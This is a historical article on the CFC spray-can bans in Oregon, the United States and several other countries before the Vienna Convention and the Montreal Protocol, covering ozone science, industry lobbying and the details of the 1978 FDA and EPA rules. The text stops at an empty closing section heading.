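# Unilateral bans on CFC aerosols before the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol

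## CFCs, the ozone layer and the main events from 1974 to 1990

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers sold them as refrigerants from the 1930s, and also as spray-can propellants after the Second World War. In 1974 two chemists argued that CFCs would slowly thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Between 1977 and 1987 the state of Oregon, the United States, Canada, Sweden, Norway and Denmark each stopped most use of CFCs in spray cans, though no treaty required it. Most other producing countries had no such ban, and the first treaty with binding limits, the Montreal Protocol, was adopted in September 1987. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* (Morrisette, 1989) divides this history into a domestic stage in the 1970s and an international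 one in the 1980s. Whether the first stage made the second easier or harder is disputed.

### What industry used CFCs for

Hoffmann and Klauder write in *Fluorocarbons*, the environmental impact statement behind the US Food and Drug Administration's 1978 aerosol rule, that workers at General Motors' research laboratory invented CFCs in the early 1930s. Of the refrigerants then in use, ethylene was flammable, sulfur dioxide was toxic and corrosive, and ammonia was all three. CFCs liquefied easily, did not burn, had low toxicity and reacted with very few substances.

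Spray cans came later, after researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that an insecticide worked much better when a pressurised refrigerant dispersed it as a fine mist. After low-pressure valves became available in the 1950s, a mixture of CFC-11 and CFC-12 became the standard propellant. CFC-12 boils at about −30 °C, so it exerts a high pressure at room temperature. Adding CFC-11, which boils at about 24 °C and exerts little pressure above atmospheric, lowers the pressure to a level that a thin can will hold.

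By 1974 aerosols accounted for 61.8% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in the United States and 65.9% across the OECD, the organisation of industrialised countries, according to figures Peter Bohm obtained from the OECD. Refrigeration and air conditioning together accounted for 23.8% in the United States and 18.1% across the OECD, and most of the rest was used to blow plastic foam. Solvent cleaning relied mainly on another compound, CFC-113. Hair products, antiperspirants and deodorants produced three-quarters of the propellant emissions from American aerosols in 1973, according to Hoffmann and Klauder.

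None of these uses destroys the chemical, so nearly all of it eventually reaches the air. A spray can releases its propellant within about six months of manufacture, but refrigerators and rigid insulating foam hold their CFCs for years. According to calculations attached to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981), 42% of all the CFC-11 that the reporting companies had ever sold for rigid foam had escaped by the end of 1980, compared with 98% of what had gone into aerosols, soft foam and minor uses. A ban on CFC spray cans therefore cuts emissions almost at once, whereas old refrigerators would keep leaking after a ban on new ones.

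The same companies' production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew by roughly 13% a year, from about 149,000 tonnes in 1960 to about 812,000 tonnes in 1974. Ian Rowlands's thesis on the politics of the ozone layer, *International Regime Formation*, derives a reported world total for all CFCs of 1,048,391 tonnes in 1974 from OECD data. The United States made 44% of this and Western Europe 32%. The total exceeds the manufacturers' own figure, probably because it includes other CFCs and countries outside their survey.

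Nineteen companies took part in that survey. A few dozen factories supplied most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer in the world, had plants or subsidiaries in the United States, the Netherlands, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina. Its American competitors included Allied Chemical, Union Carbide, Pennwalt and Kaiser. In Europe the main producers were Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, Hoechst and Kali-Chemie in West Germany, Rhône-Poulenc and Ugine Kuhlmann in France, and Montedison in Italy. Japan had Daikin, Asahi Glass, Mitsui Fluorochemicals and Showa Denko.

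### The Molina–Rowland hypothesis

CFC manufacturers began to wonder where the gas went before anyone had accused it of harm. In 1972 DuPont invited its competitors to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons, and the research panel that grew out of it eventually spent at least $20 million, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Separately, in 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan presented work on how chlorine could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer that begins 8 to 16 km up, depending on latitude, and ends at about 50 km. The only sources of stratospheric chlorine then identified were volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California,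 Irvine, reported in the journal *Nature* that CFCs were a much bigger source.

Molina and Rowland's argument starts from the stability of CFCs. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so neither rain nor the sea removes them from the air. Hydroxyl, the radical that breaks down many other gases in the lower atmosphere, does not react with them, and they do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the ground. Measurements were consistent with this, as the air contained roughly as much CFC-11 and CFC-12 as industry had produced up to then. Molina and Rowland estimated that a molecule lasts between 40 and 150 years.

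Because nothing removes them lower down, CFC molecules mix slowly upwards. Above about 20 km they are exposed to ultraviolet light of 175 to 220 nanometres, which lies between the wavelengths that oxygen and ozone absorb most strongly. This light splits a chlorine atom from the molecule. Molina and Rowland calculated that most of this happens at 25 to 35 km, where ozone is plentiful.

The chlorine atom then enters a two-step cycle:

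Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two reactions turn an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is a catalyst, so it comes out unchanged and can react again, and a single atom can destroy about 10,000 ozone molecules. Methane interrupts the cycle by converting chlorine into hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone, but hydroxyl can release the chlorine again. The damage ends permanently only when the chlorine drifts down to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it.

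Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so when CFCs speed up ozone destruction, the ozone layer settles at a lower level where production and destruction balance again. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. In mid-latitudes, the percentage rise in UV-B, the harmful band, is about twice the percentage loss of ozone, according to the United Nations Environment Programme bulletin *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980). Surveys of light-skinned people in the United States linked each 1% increase in UV-B to about 2% more skin cancers of the more common, less dangerous kinds. At these rates, a 5% loss of ozone would mean about 20% more of these cancers in such a population. There was less evidence about effects on melanoma, crops and sea life.

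In that paper, Molina and Rowland compared CFCs with a proposed fleet of supersonic aircraft, whose nitric oxide emissions earlier work had linked to a 6% loss of ozone. They estimated that if CFC production continued at its 1972 rate, CFCs would eventually release chlorine atoms about as fast as the aircraft would have released nitric oxide. Chlorine is the more efficient catalyst for destroying ozone, but they gave no percentage for the loss CFCs would cause.

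They also drew attention to the delay between emissions and their full effect. At constant emissions, the concentration of CFCs would keep rising for decades, to between 10 and 30 times its level at the time. If ozone loss from CFCs were ever measured, it would get worse for some time even after emissions stopped, and recovery could take as long as the molecules last. This made the policy question difficult, because a government that waited to act until damage had been measured would by then be committed to more damage.

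### Forecasts of ozone loss

In September 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences, a private society with a mandate to advise the federal government, published its first report on the threat. It estimated an eventual ozone loss of 2 to 20%, most likely between 6 and 7.5%. The European Commission's *Fluorocarbons in the environment* (1977) rounded this to about 7% and noted that half of the loss would take some 50 years to occur. The Academy's committee wrote that selective regulation was "almost certain to be necessary at some time", but advised waiting up to two years for better data. The *New York Times* reported that scientists backed new curbs on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* reported that they opposed a ban.

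*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that in November 1979 a second Academy panel raised the predicted ozone loss to 16.5%, with half of that loss expected within 30 years. The Academy's 1982 report lowered the prediction to between 5 and 9%, and an update for 1983, published in 1984, lowered it again to between 2 and 4%. Predictions by the international scientific committee that UNEP convened also fell, from 15% in 1979 to between 3 and 5% by 1984.

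All of these numbers came from models. Each was an estimate of how much less ozone there would be than without CFCs if the world kept releasing them at a fixed rate until the atmosphere reached a steady state. Most of the models were one-dimensional. They treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, averaged over the globe, so they could not show differences between seasons or latitudes. The forecasts changed because chemists measured reaction rates more accurately and modellers improved the models, not because anyone had observed a change in the ozone layer.

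The models of 1979 implied that CFCs had already removed about 2% of the world's ozone, but UNEP estimated that the monitoring network could not detect a trend smaller than 3 to 6%. According to the European Commission, ozone over the middle latitudes varies by as much as 25% either way from day to day. DuPont was right when it stated in 1979 that no one had ever detected any ozone depletion, but this was weak evidence against the hypothesis, since a loss of the predicted size would have been too small to detect. The models did have weaknesses, and none of them had predicted the seasonal "ozone hole" over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in May 1985.

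The forecasts explain less of the policy record than one might expect. The United States wrote its aerosol rules when the best estimate was about 7%. A British government report of April 1976 gave a similar figure, 8% over 100 years, but did not treat it as significant. Governments concluded their first ozone treaty in March 1985, when the estimates were near their lowest. James Lovelock, the British scientist who had first detected CFCs in the air, said in 1984 that politicians would probably never have legislated in 1975 if they had known what atmospheric chemists had learned since.

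### A framework convention and a protocol

The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a framework convention, a type of treaty that commits states to a common aim, to cooperation and to a procedure for agreeing more later, but sets no numerical limits. According to Andersen and colleagues, the parties agreed to conduct joint research, observe the atmosphere and exchange information, and accepted a general duty to adopt policies against activities that might alter the ozone layer. The convention mentions CFCs only in an annex, among many substances that might affect ozone. A separate resolution encouraged work on a CFC protocol, but Rowlands points out that even there delegates would acknowledge only that CFCs might harm the ozone layer.

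A protocol is a further treaty under the convention, and it sets the binding limits. States that have joined the convention do not have to join the protocol. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required cuts in CFCs and capped halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers.

The two-step design has an obvious drawback, since a government can sign the first treaty and change nothing at home. But it gives the parties a standing forum and a text they can tighten without starting again. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can "adjust" it to speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, and amend it to add new ones. They did both in London in 1990.

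### Chronology

The bans took effect over ten years, the last of them in the same year as the Montreal Protocol, though accounts of the period often call them "the 1978 bans", after the year the American agencies issued their rules. The Canadian, Norwegian and Danish dates in this list come from Rowlands.

- June 1974: Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis.
- 1975: Oregon passes the first law against CFC spray cans.
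- September 1976: The National Academy of Sciences forecasts an eventual ozone loss of about 7%.
- March 1977: A UNEP meeting in Washington draws up a World Plan of Action on the ozone layer, a programme of research.
- 1977: Oregon's ban takes effect.
- March 1978: US agencies issue the federal aerosol rules, which take effect in steps between October 1978 and April 1979.
- 30 June 1979: Sweden's ban, enacted in January 1978, takes effect.
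- November 1979: The Academy raises its forecast to 16.5%.
- 1980: Canada's ban takes effect. The European Community agrees to cap its production capacity and to cut aerosol use, without a ban.
- 1 July 1981: Norway's ban takes effect.
- 1984: The Academy lowers its forecast to 2 to 4%. Denmark adopts a ban.
- March 1985: Governments conclude the Vienna Convention.
- May 1985: The British Antarctic Survey reports the ozone hole.
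- 1 January 1987: Denmark's ban takes effect.
- 16 September 1987: Twenty-four countries and the European Commission sign the Montreal Protocol.
- March 1988: The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of more than 100 scientists, reports measured ozone loss and strong evidence that CFCs are a cause.
- 1 January 1989: The Montreal Protocol enters into force.
- June 1990: The parties, meeting in London, speed up the cuts, add carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and further CFCs, and create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

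## Oregon's 1975 law, consumer pressure and the move to a federal ban

Oregon passed the first ban on CFC spray cans in June 1975, a year after Molina and Rowland's paper and almost three years before federal agencies issued their own ban. In the meantime, the US Senate voted down a national ban, but many shoppers and manufacturers gave up CFC propellants anyway. By the time the federal rules took effect, CFC emissions from American spray cans had fallen by about two-fifths.

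### What Oregon banned

Walt Browne, a legislator from Clackamas County near Portland, sponsored the Oregon bill. *Aerosol spray ban bill closer to enactment* (1975), a story in the local Sandy Post, covers the bill's committee stage that April. Robert O'Brien, a chemist at Portland State University, testified that CFCs certainly destroy ozone, but that it was uncertain how much and how fast. Clark Hoffman, a DuPont chemist who spoke at the request of the Oregon Retail Council, urged the committee to wait for the results of industry research. The committee approved the bill 4–0, with three other members out of the room when the motion came.

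The law, as later codified, prohibits selling aerosol sprays with CFC propellants in Oregon after 1 March 1977, offering them for sale, or giving them away as a sales inducement. It covers CFC-11, CFC-12 and any other saturated CFC that contains no hydrogen. (Compounds with hydrogen mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere.) Sprays for asthma and other respiratory disorders are exempt. Other medical sprays are exempt only if the State Board of Pharmacy rules that they are essential to their purpose. A violation is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious class of misdemeanor in Oregon.

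The ban does not forbid anyone to own or use a CFC spray, and a separate clause permits wholesale transactions, including transport and warehousing. A distributor could therefore keep CFC cans in an Oregon warehouse and ship them to shops in other states. OregonLaws' *Prohibition on sale or promotion* lists a 1977 opinion by the state's attorney general that the ban did not cover sales outside Oregon.

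In its findings, the legislature estimated that ozone loss would reach 13% by 2014 if production kept growing at 10% a year, and about 3.5% by 1990 even if production stopped immediately. The National Academy of Sciences contradicted the second estimate a year later, forecasting that a loss of that size was about 50 years away even if emissions continued.

### Other states and the case for one federal rule

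*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, reports that legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs in 1975. New York required companies to label aerosols that contained CFCs. Under the state's *Distribution and sale of products containing chlorofluorocarbon compounds* (New York State Senate), the environment commissioner had to be ready to restrict or prohibit CFC spray cans from 1 January 1978 if he found that their sale would do significant harm. Minnesota and Maine passed laws in 1977.

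The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record a debate on 30 April about a bill to ban aerosol containers starting in 1980. The manager of a plant in Sparks, which filled 14 million units of hair spray, rug cleaner and similar products and employed about 35 people, said the bill would put it out of business. Other witnesses feared for the state's warehousing trade, and the sponsor accepted that the bill would have to let companies sell cans from Nevada warehouses to other states. Hoffman, who also testified, pointed out that Nevada released only one-sixteenth of 1% of the world's CFCs. The bill clearly threatened local businesses and would have done almost nothing for the ozone layer, an objection that any small jurisdiction acting alone has to face.

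Under state laws, a manufacturer that sells nationwide must track each state's deadline, label and exemptions, and then either hold separate stocks or reformulate its product to suit the strictest state. Minnesota Legislature (1977), for example, exempted CFCs for cleaning and repairing electronic equipment, whereas Oregon exempted only medical uses. A single federal rule would give manufacturers one deadline and one list of exemptions, and it could also limit what states did. Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, notes that under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 a state could regulate CFCs further only if its rule was stricter than the federal one and did not unduly burden interstate commerce.

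There is little evidence that this reasoning influenced CFC companies. The closest is Hoffman's remark in Nevada that federal action would matter more than state action, and that Congress was considering a bill which should pass that session. But he also asked for two to three years of further research before anyone legislated, so the remark looks more like an argument against the Nevada bill than a request for a federal one. DuPont was lobbying Congress and the federal agencies for the same delay. Some harmonisation did follow the federal rules. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 38, §1601. Aerosol Spray* shows that Maine amended its law in 1979 to exempt whatever the federal government classed as essential.

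### Consumers and Johnson Wax

Congress held its first hearings on CFCs in 1974 but passed neither of the two bills before it. Nangle credits consumers with the first reductions, because they turned away from aerosols and sent Congress large numbers of letters. This was in effect a boycott, and it was easy to join because roll-on deodorants and pump sprays were already on sale.

On 17 June 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products now called SC Johnson, announced that it had removed CFCs from its production lines. It took out full-page newspaper advertisements and planned a new label saying that the can contained "no freon or other fluorocarbons claimed to harm the ozone layer". Freon was DuPont's brand name for CFCs.

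The decision also cost Johnson Wax little, since under 5% of its American aerosol business used CFCs, according to a July 1975 *New Scientist* report cited by Rowlands. In Britain, where the share was 20%, the company did not make the change. The report attributed this partly to differences in product formulas and in public reaction to the ozone scare, but Rowlands thinks cost probably played a part too.

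*Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, a corporate history page by SC Johnson, instead describes the ban as worldwide and says the company gave up its British antiperspirant business, in which it led the market. Both accounts could be true if the company left Britain out at first and withdrew later. A report written within weeks is better evidence of what it did in the summer of 1975. The page also says that the replacement propellants, propane and isobutane, were among the cheapest gases available and saved the company millions of dollars.

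Other large consumer-goods companies followed, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that their decisions put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout* describes the drawbacks of the substitutes. Hydrocarbons such as propane are highly flammable, compressed gases such as carbon dioxide lose pressure as the can empties, and mechanical pumps do not produce an even, fine mist. This hardly matters for a furniture polish but matters more for an antiperspirant, and a company with a large personal-care business had more to lose than Johnson Wax did.

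### Industry's case for waiting

DuPont did not deny that CFCs might be harmful, but argued that nobody had shown it yet and that two or three years of research would settle the matter at little risk. In an October 1975 advertisement in the journal *Science*, the company said that "there is time to find the answer" and asked for more facts "before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence". Igor Sobolev of Kaiser Aluminum & Chemical, another producer, warned that laws based on unproven speculation could disrupt the economy "and indeed our way of life".

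Companies backed this with large economic figures. A DuPont spokesman said that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. A US Department of Commerce study calculated that a ban on CFCs from 1978 could cost billions of dollars and affect millions of jobs, including more than 466,000 in refrigeration. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of an aerosol ban because they include uses of CFCs that, unlike aerosols, had no substitute. In 1977 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that an aerosol ban would cost the aerosol industry between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years.

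DuPont also pledged to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", and Hoffman repeated a version of the pledge in Nevada. This made the request for delay look reasonable, since the company was offering to accept the findings of research it was helping to pay for. But DuPont set no threshold for "significant" and named nobody to judge which research was credible, so in practice it would decide for itself whether the condition had been met. It continued to make CFCs after the Academy published its forecast in 1976.

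The request for more time had better scientific support than the economic figures did. The Academy calculated that if the United States and other countries halved CFC emissions in 1979 instead of 1977, the extra ozone loss at any later date would be at most one-sixth of 1%. *Resources* estimates the health effect at perhaps fewer than five additional deaths a year, more than a century later.

### From the IMOS report to the 1977 proposals

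In June 1975 a federal task force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, known as IMOS, published the government's first assessment. It recommended restrictions only if the Academy's study, then in progress, confirmed its findings, which gave regulators a reason to wait. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulated household cleaners and air fresheners, rejected a ban requested by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The commission's reason was insufficient evidence, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

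Congress was also reluctant to impose a ban. On 5 August 1976 the Senate voted on an amendment by Bob Packwood of Oregon to ban CFCs in spray cans from January 1978, unless the EPA decided that they posed no significant risk. The ban would have taken effect even if the risk remained uncertain, whereas IMOS had allowed uncertainty to delay one. The Senate rejected the amendment by 64 votes to 28, according to *Aerosol Sprays* (1976), from the League of Conservation Voters' voting scorecard.

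The Academy's report of 13 September 1976 met the condition that IMOS had set. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated the deodorants and hair sprays that made up most of the market. Despite the Academy's advice to wait for better data, the FDA's commissioner wrote on 12 October to the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House's environmental advisers, that he intended to phase out CFC propellants. According to Hoffmann and Klauder, he agreed that more research would be useful but thought delay was not warranted when the possible harm was long-lasting and the products were mostly conveniences of negligible benefit.

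The commissioner and the Academy largely agreed about the atmosphere. The Academy had shown that waiting would do little damage. But even a little damage is worth accepting only if new evidence might change the decision, and the commissioner saw little to lose by acting first because pumps and hydrocarbons were available. The same reasoning would not have worked for refrigerators.

The EPA then confirmed that it would phase out non-essential CFC propellants in pesticides and other products under its control. On 24 November the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reversed itself and granted the Natural Resources Defense Council's petition. It found that the propellants appeared to present an unreasonable risk, and that no safety standard short of a ban could protect the public. But it said it might drop its own rule if the EPA proposed one under the new Toxic Substances Control Act within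 a reasonable time.

In April 1977 the FDA ordered warning labels on the CFC aerosols it regulated, to encourage shoppers to cut back while federal agencies prepared a ban. In May the FDA and the EPA proposed ending most use of CFC propellants in stages, starting in October 1978. The EPA's proposal also covered products regulated by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). In its announcement, the CPSC compared the industry's expected losses with a gain for consumers of $58 million to $240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less.

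### How much of the fall came before the ban

The share of American aerosol products that used CFCs dropped from 50% in 1974 to 29% in 1977, according to figures from *New Scientist* that Rowlands cites. In May 1977 the agencies estimated a higher share, between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion cans sold each year. Emissions fell by a similar proportion to the *New Scientist* figures. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that American aerosols emitted 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41% before the first federal prohibition took effect.

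Some of the fall in CFC use had nothing to do with the ozone layer. The recession of 1974–75 cut sales of many goods, and hydrocarbons were cheaper than CFCs. But Resources reports that CFC use kept falling in 1976, when the American economy was growing again, and that all of the 15% fall in world use in 1975 took place in the United States. Europe also had a recession, so the publicity and companies' response to it must account for a good part of the difference.

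Not all of the decline was strictly voluntary, either. A company that reformulated its hair spray in 1977 knew that Oregon's ban began that March and that the FDA intended to impose a national one. Even in 1975, with bills before Congress and a dozen state legislatures, a sensible manufacturer would have allowed for a ban. The federal rules are least likely to have influenced the 1975 part of the decline, since no agency had yet proposed them.

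The rules could therefore remove at most the remaining 300 million pounds of CFCs, minus whatever the agencies exempted. That was still more than the market had removed in four years. The remainder was probably harder to eliminate, because the companies that switched first, like Johnson Wax, tended to have the least to reformulate. A ban also kept companies that had switched from going back to CFCs once the publicity died down.

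## What the 1978 United States rules banned and exempted

On 17 March 1978 the FDA and the EPA issued final rules against CFC propellants, and the CPSC announced that it would leave regulation of its share of the market to the EPA. The Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)*, a folder of White House papers, contains all three notices. No single American statute covered every kind of spray can, so the agencies combined two to create a national ban.

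### How the agencies divided the market

According to the CPSC, the FDA regulated about 85% of the American products that used CFC propellants. Of the rest, the EPA regulated pesticides and industrial sprays, and the CPSC regulated household products.

The FDA banned CFC propellants under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which outlaws "adulterated" and "misbranded" products. Its rule put every food, drug, cosmetic and medical device with a CFC propellant into those categories, apart from a short list of exemptions. A CFC hair spray was therefore illegal in much the same way as contaminated food. Any drug in such a can also became a "new drug", which a company may sell only after the FDA approves an application for it.

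The EPA used section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets it ban chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The act covers the manufacture of CFCs but excludes foods, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices. In 1977 the EPA had proposed to stop the production of CFCs for nearly all propellant uses, whichever agency regulated the final product. Several commenters objected that this exceeded its powers. The EPA largely agreed and exempted CFCs made for products the FDA regulates. The act also excludes pesticides, but the EPA kept control over CFCs made for them, reasoning that a CFC becomes part of a pesticide only when a company mixes the two.

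The EPA's ban on making propellant gas therefore did not formally apply to gas for deodorants and hair sprays, which made up most of the market. Only the FDA's rule against finished cans covered those products. This probably made little difference within the United States, since few companies would buy gas for cans they could not lawfully fill.

The exemption could still have become a loophole, because the CFC in a refrigerator is the same chemical as the CFC in a deodorant, and an inspector cannot tell the intended use from a tank of it. The EPA therefore presumed that its own rule applied unless a manufacturer could clearly show that the gas was for an FDA product. Manufacturers that still supplied any propellant gas had to collect a signed statement from each customer specifying whether the purchase was for a permitted propellant use or something else. Companies that made or filled CFC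 propellants under the EPA's exemptions also had to file annual reports in 1980, 1981 and 1982, which the agency planned to use to choose which plants to inspect.

The CPSC issued no ban but kept the warning-label rule it had adopted in 1977. That rule was broader than the EPA's ban because it also covered exempt products.

### Dates, existing stock and exports

The restrictions moved down the supply chain in steps:

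- After 15 October 1978, no company could make CFCs for the propellant uses that the EPA had banned.
- From 15 December 1978, no company could fill cans with CFC propellant for a banned use.
- From 15 April 1979, no company could ship a finished product into interstate commerce for the first time.

A filler thus had two months to use up its last deliveries of gas and another four to ship the finished cans. Only the FDA's rule set the April date. The EPA had also proposed restricting the distribution of finished cans, but dropped the restriction because stopping production and filling would be enough.

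Neither agency recalled any products. Cans already in shops or in commercial distribution in April 1979 could stay on sale until they ran out, as EPA told the public when the first date arrived. The federal rules cut off the supply without restricting shops, whereas Oregon had banned only the sale.

From 15 December 1978, the EPA also banned imports of CFCs for banned propellant uses and of finished cans containing them. It argued that companies could otherwise fill the same cans abroad and sell them in the United States, which would make the rule meaningless.

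The EPA also banned companies from filling aerosol cans with CFCs for export, with the same exemptions as for the domestic market. The Toxic Substances Control Act generally does not apply to goods made for export unless they endanger health or the environment in the United States. The EPA found that CFC sprays did, because CFCs released anywhere in the world also thin the ozone layer over the United States.

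This left two gaps. First, a company could still export CFCs in bulk, and a foreign filler could put them into spray cans. The EPA believed that very little of the bulk trade was for propellants, and said it would reconsider if that changed. Second, the EPA's exemption for FDA products also applied to exports, and the FDA declined to take a final position on whether the Toxic Substances Control Act covered exported cosmetics that the FDA's own statute did not reach. The rules therefore left it unclear whether an American company could keep filling CFC hair sprays for foreign customers. One commenter asked the FDA to stop the overseas subsidiaries of American companies from making or selling CFCs for aerosols, but the agency replied that it had no authority to do so.

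### What counted as a propellant

The EPA defined an aerosol propellant as a liquefied or compressed gas whose purpose is to expel from a container a liquid or solid "different from the aerosol propellant". Whether a CFC was legal therefore depended on its function in the can. The EPA gave the example of a can in which CFC-12 pushes out CFC-113, a solvent. The rule covered the CFC-12 but not the CFC-113, so the manufacturer could keep selling the solvent if it replaced the propellant. The rule did not apply to a can containing only CFC-12, such as a spray for chilling things, because there was no other material to expel.

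This distinction is odd as environmental policy, since a can of pure CFC-12 releases more CFC than a deodorant of the same size. It arose because the agencies had collected evidence on propellants first and were still holding hearings on other uses, including solvents and refrigerants.

The FDA's definition was similar, with an exception for CFCs that aerate foamed or sprayed foods. The hardest cases were sprays that numb sore muscles by cooling the skin. The rule did not cover three of these because they were pure CFC. It also did not cover a mixture of 83% CFC and 17% ethyl chloride, because the ethyl chloride did not depend on the CFC to leave the can. But the FDA ruled that the ban applied to a spray that combined two CFCs with menthol, camphor, methyl salicylate and alcohol, because the CFCs expelled the other ingredients, even though they also did the cooling. The FDA explained that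 many propellants have a second function, and that if this were enough for an exemption, a large part of the market could claim one.

A commenter asked the FDA to exempt an atomiser that sprayed anaesthetic into a patient's throat, using CFC from a second container attached to the first. The FDA refused. The request also led the agency to notice that its draft definition might miss such devices, so it broadened the definition to cover a propellant in "a separate container".

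### The essential-use test

Anyone could petition the FDA to exempt a product. The petitioner had to show all of the following:

- There is no technically feasible alternative to the CFC in that product.
- The product provides a substantial benefit to health, the environment or the public, which would be unobtainable without the CFC.
- The use releases no significant amount of CFCs, or the consequences of forbidding it would justify the release.

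The final rule exempted steroid sprays for the nose, inhaled steroids, inhaled bronchodilators (which open the airways in asthma), contraceptive vaginal foams and inhaled ergotamine tartrate, a migraine drug. All the inhaled products had to come in metered-dose containers, which release a fixed amount at each press. Exempt products still needed drug approval. Some bronchodilators and foams had never been approved, and their makers had to file an application by 15 June 1978.

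Ergotamine, which was not in the 1977 proposal, is an example of a successful case for exemption. A commenter gave evidence that no other delivery system was feasible and that the inhaled drug worked as fast as an injection into muscle. Patients too nauseous to keep a tablet down could still use it. The container held only 7 grams and had a metering valve, so it released very little. The FDA agreed that patients could not get this benefit from any other medicine they could take themselves.

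A spray of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic for the mouth and gums, nearly qualified for an exemption. Its supporters explained why ointments and other propellants were unsuitable, and pointed out that the spray used only small amounts of CFC. But they did not explain why a dentist could not inject the drug or apply it with a cotton swab. The FDA rejected the request and invited a fuller petition.

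The final rule classed cytology fixative sprays as non-essential, although the FDA had treated them as essential in both its labelling rule and the 1977 proposal. These sprays preserve cells on a microscope slide, for instance in tests for cancer. On re-examination, the FDA found that the fixative worked just as well from a pump bottle or a dropper. Where a laboratory prepares the specimens itself, 95% alcohol would do. A medically important product could therefore fail the test, because the CFC in it also had to be necessary.

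Several applicants sought exemptions on the grounds that their products released little CFC. DuPont's chemist had made the same argument about Nevada. The applicants included makers or users of a powdered wound dressing, a cortisone spray and a dry shampoo for hospital patients, whose manufacturer submitted a favorable survey of nurses. The FDA turned them all down because other ways of applying the product were available or the applicant had not ruled them out. If it had accepted small quantities as sufficient grounds, almost any individual brand would have qualified.

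The EPA was more lenient. It exempted some narrow uses, such as devices that release a foul smell to warn miners of danger, release agents for plastic moulds, and certain insect sprays for aircraft and commercial food premises. It also exempted whole categories: articles necessary for the safe operation and maintenance of aircraft, and non-consumer cleaners, lubricants and coatings for electrical equipment. The EPA said that most of these products were important for public safety or welfare, and that it lacked the information to identify those that were not. It exempted military uses separately, under an agreement that the Department of Defense would switch to alternatives wherever they existed.

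Missing evidence therefore counted against a hand lotion for dentists, which the FDA regulated, but in favour of an aircraft lubricant, which the EPA regulated. The EPA's approach is defensible if wrongly refusing an exemption could contribute to a plane crash, but it meant that nobody had checked whether each aircraft spray needed CFCs.

### How the FDA answered its critics

The American Chemical Society objected that this was the first regulation to rest on an "unverified scientific projection", and called that "a very dangerous precedent". Other critics asked for delays of a few months to three years. Some wanted the government to wait until instruments had measured a fall in ozone.

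The FDA accepted that the forecasts were uncertain. Its main argument was that the law did not require it to wait for an injury before acting to prevent one. It added that parts of the models had passed experimental tests, that nobody could say when the remaining questions would be settled, and that the rule affected only non-essential uses. The agency said it would suspend or withdraw the rule if new research removed the concern.

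It also answered those who cited the National Academy of Sciences' September 1976 advice to wait up to two years. The first restrictions would begin in October 1978, just after those two years ended, so research could continue for the full period while manufacturers reformulated their products.

The forecast of ozone loss had also risen. A NASA assessment now put the eventual loss at between 10.8 and 16.5%, against about 7% in the Academy's report. When one manufacturer argued that falling sales of CFC propellants allowed time for a delay, the FDA replied that the higher forecast more than offset the fall in sales. Relying on that forecast was risky, because it had risen largely after chemists found they had badly misjudged the speed of one reaction. In its December 1977 update, which the FDA quoted, the Academy counted this among several major upheavals and said that nobody could foresee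 how many more to expect, though they were becoming less likely. More followed, and by 1984 the Academy's estimate was below its 1976 level. The critics were right that the estimate was unstable, but the case for acting on products with ready substitutes depended much less on the exact figure.

Two commenters argued that the United States should wait because most other countries had not begun to regulate. The FDA acknowledged disagreement within and between countries about how urgent the problem was. It pointed only to signs of concern, such as the UNEP meeting of March 1977, and did not claim that other countries were about to follow. Elsewhere in the same document (Reagan Library copy), it argued that a worldwide reduction was necessary and could not happen unless the United States took strong action itself. It offered no evidence for this argument, and the rule did not depend on it.

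Someone also suggested a tax on CFC sprays instead of a ban. The FDA doubted that a tax would cut sales enough, and noted that only Congress could impose one. It also objected that a tax would let the people most willing to pay decide how much risk everyone else had to bear. It responded similarly to a complaint about consumers' freedom of choice, saying that the consequences of using a CFC spray affected other people as well as the buyer.

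### What the ban achieved and what it cost

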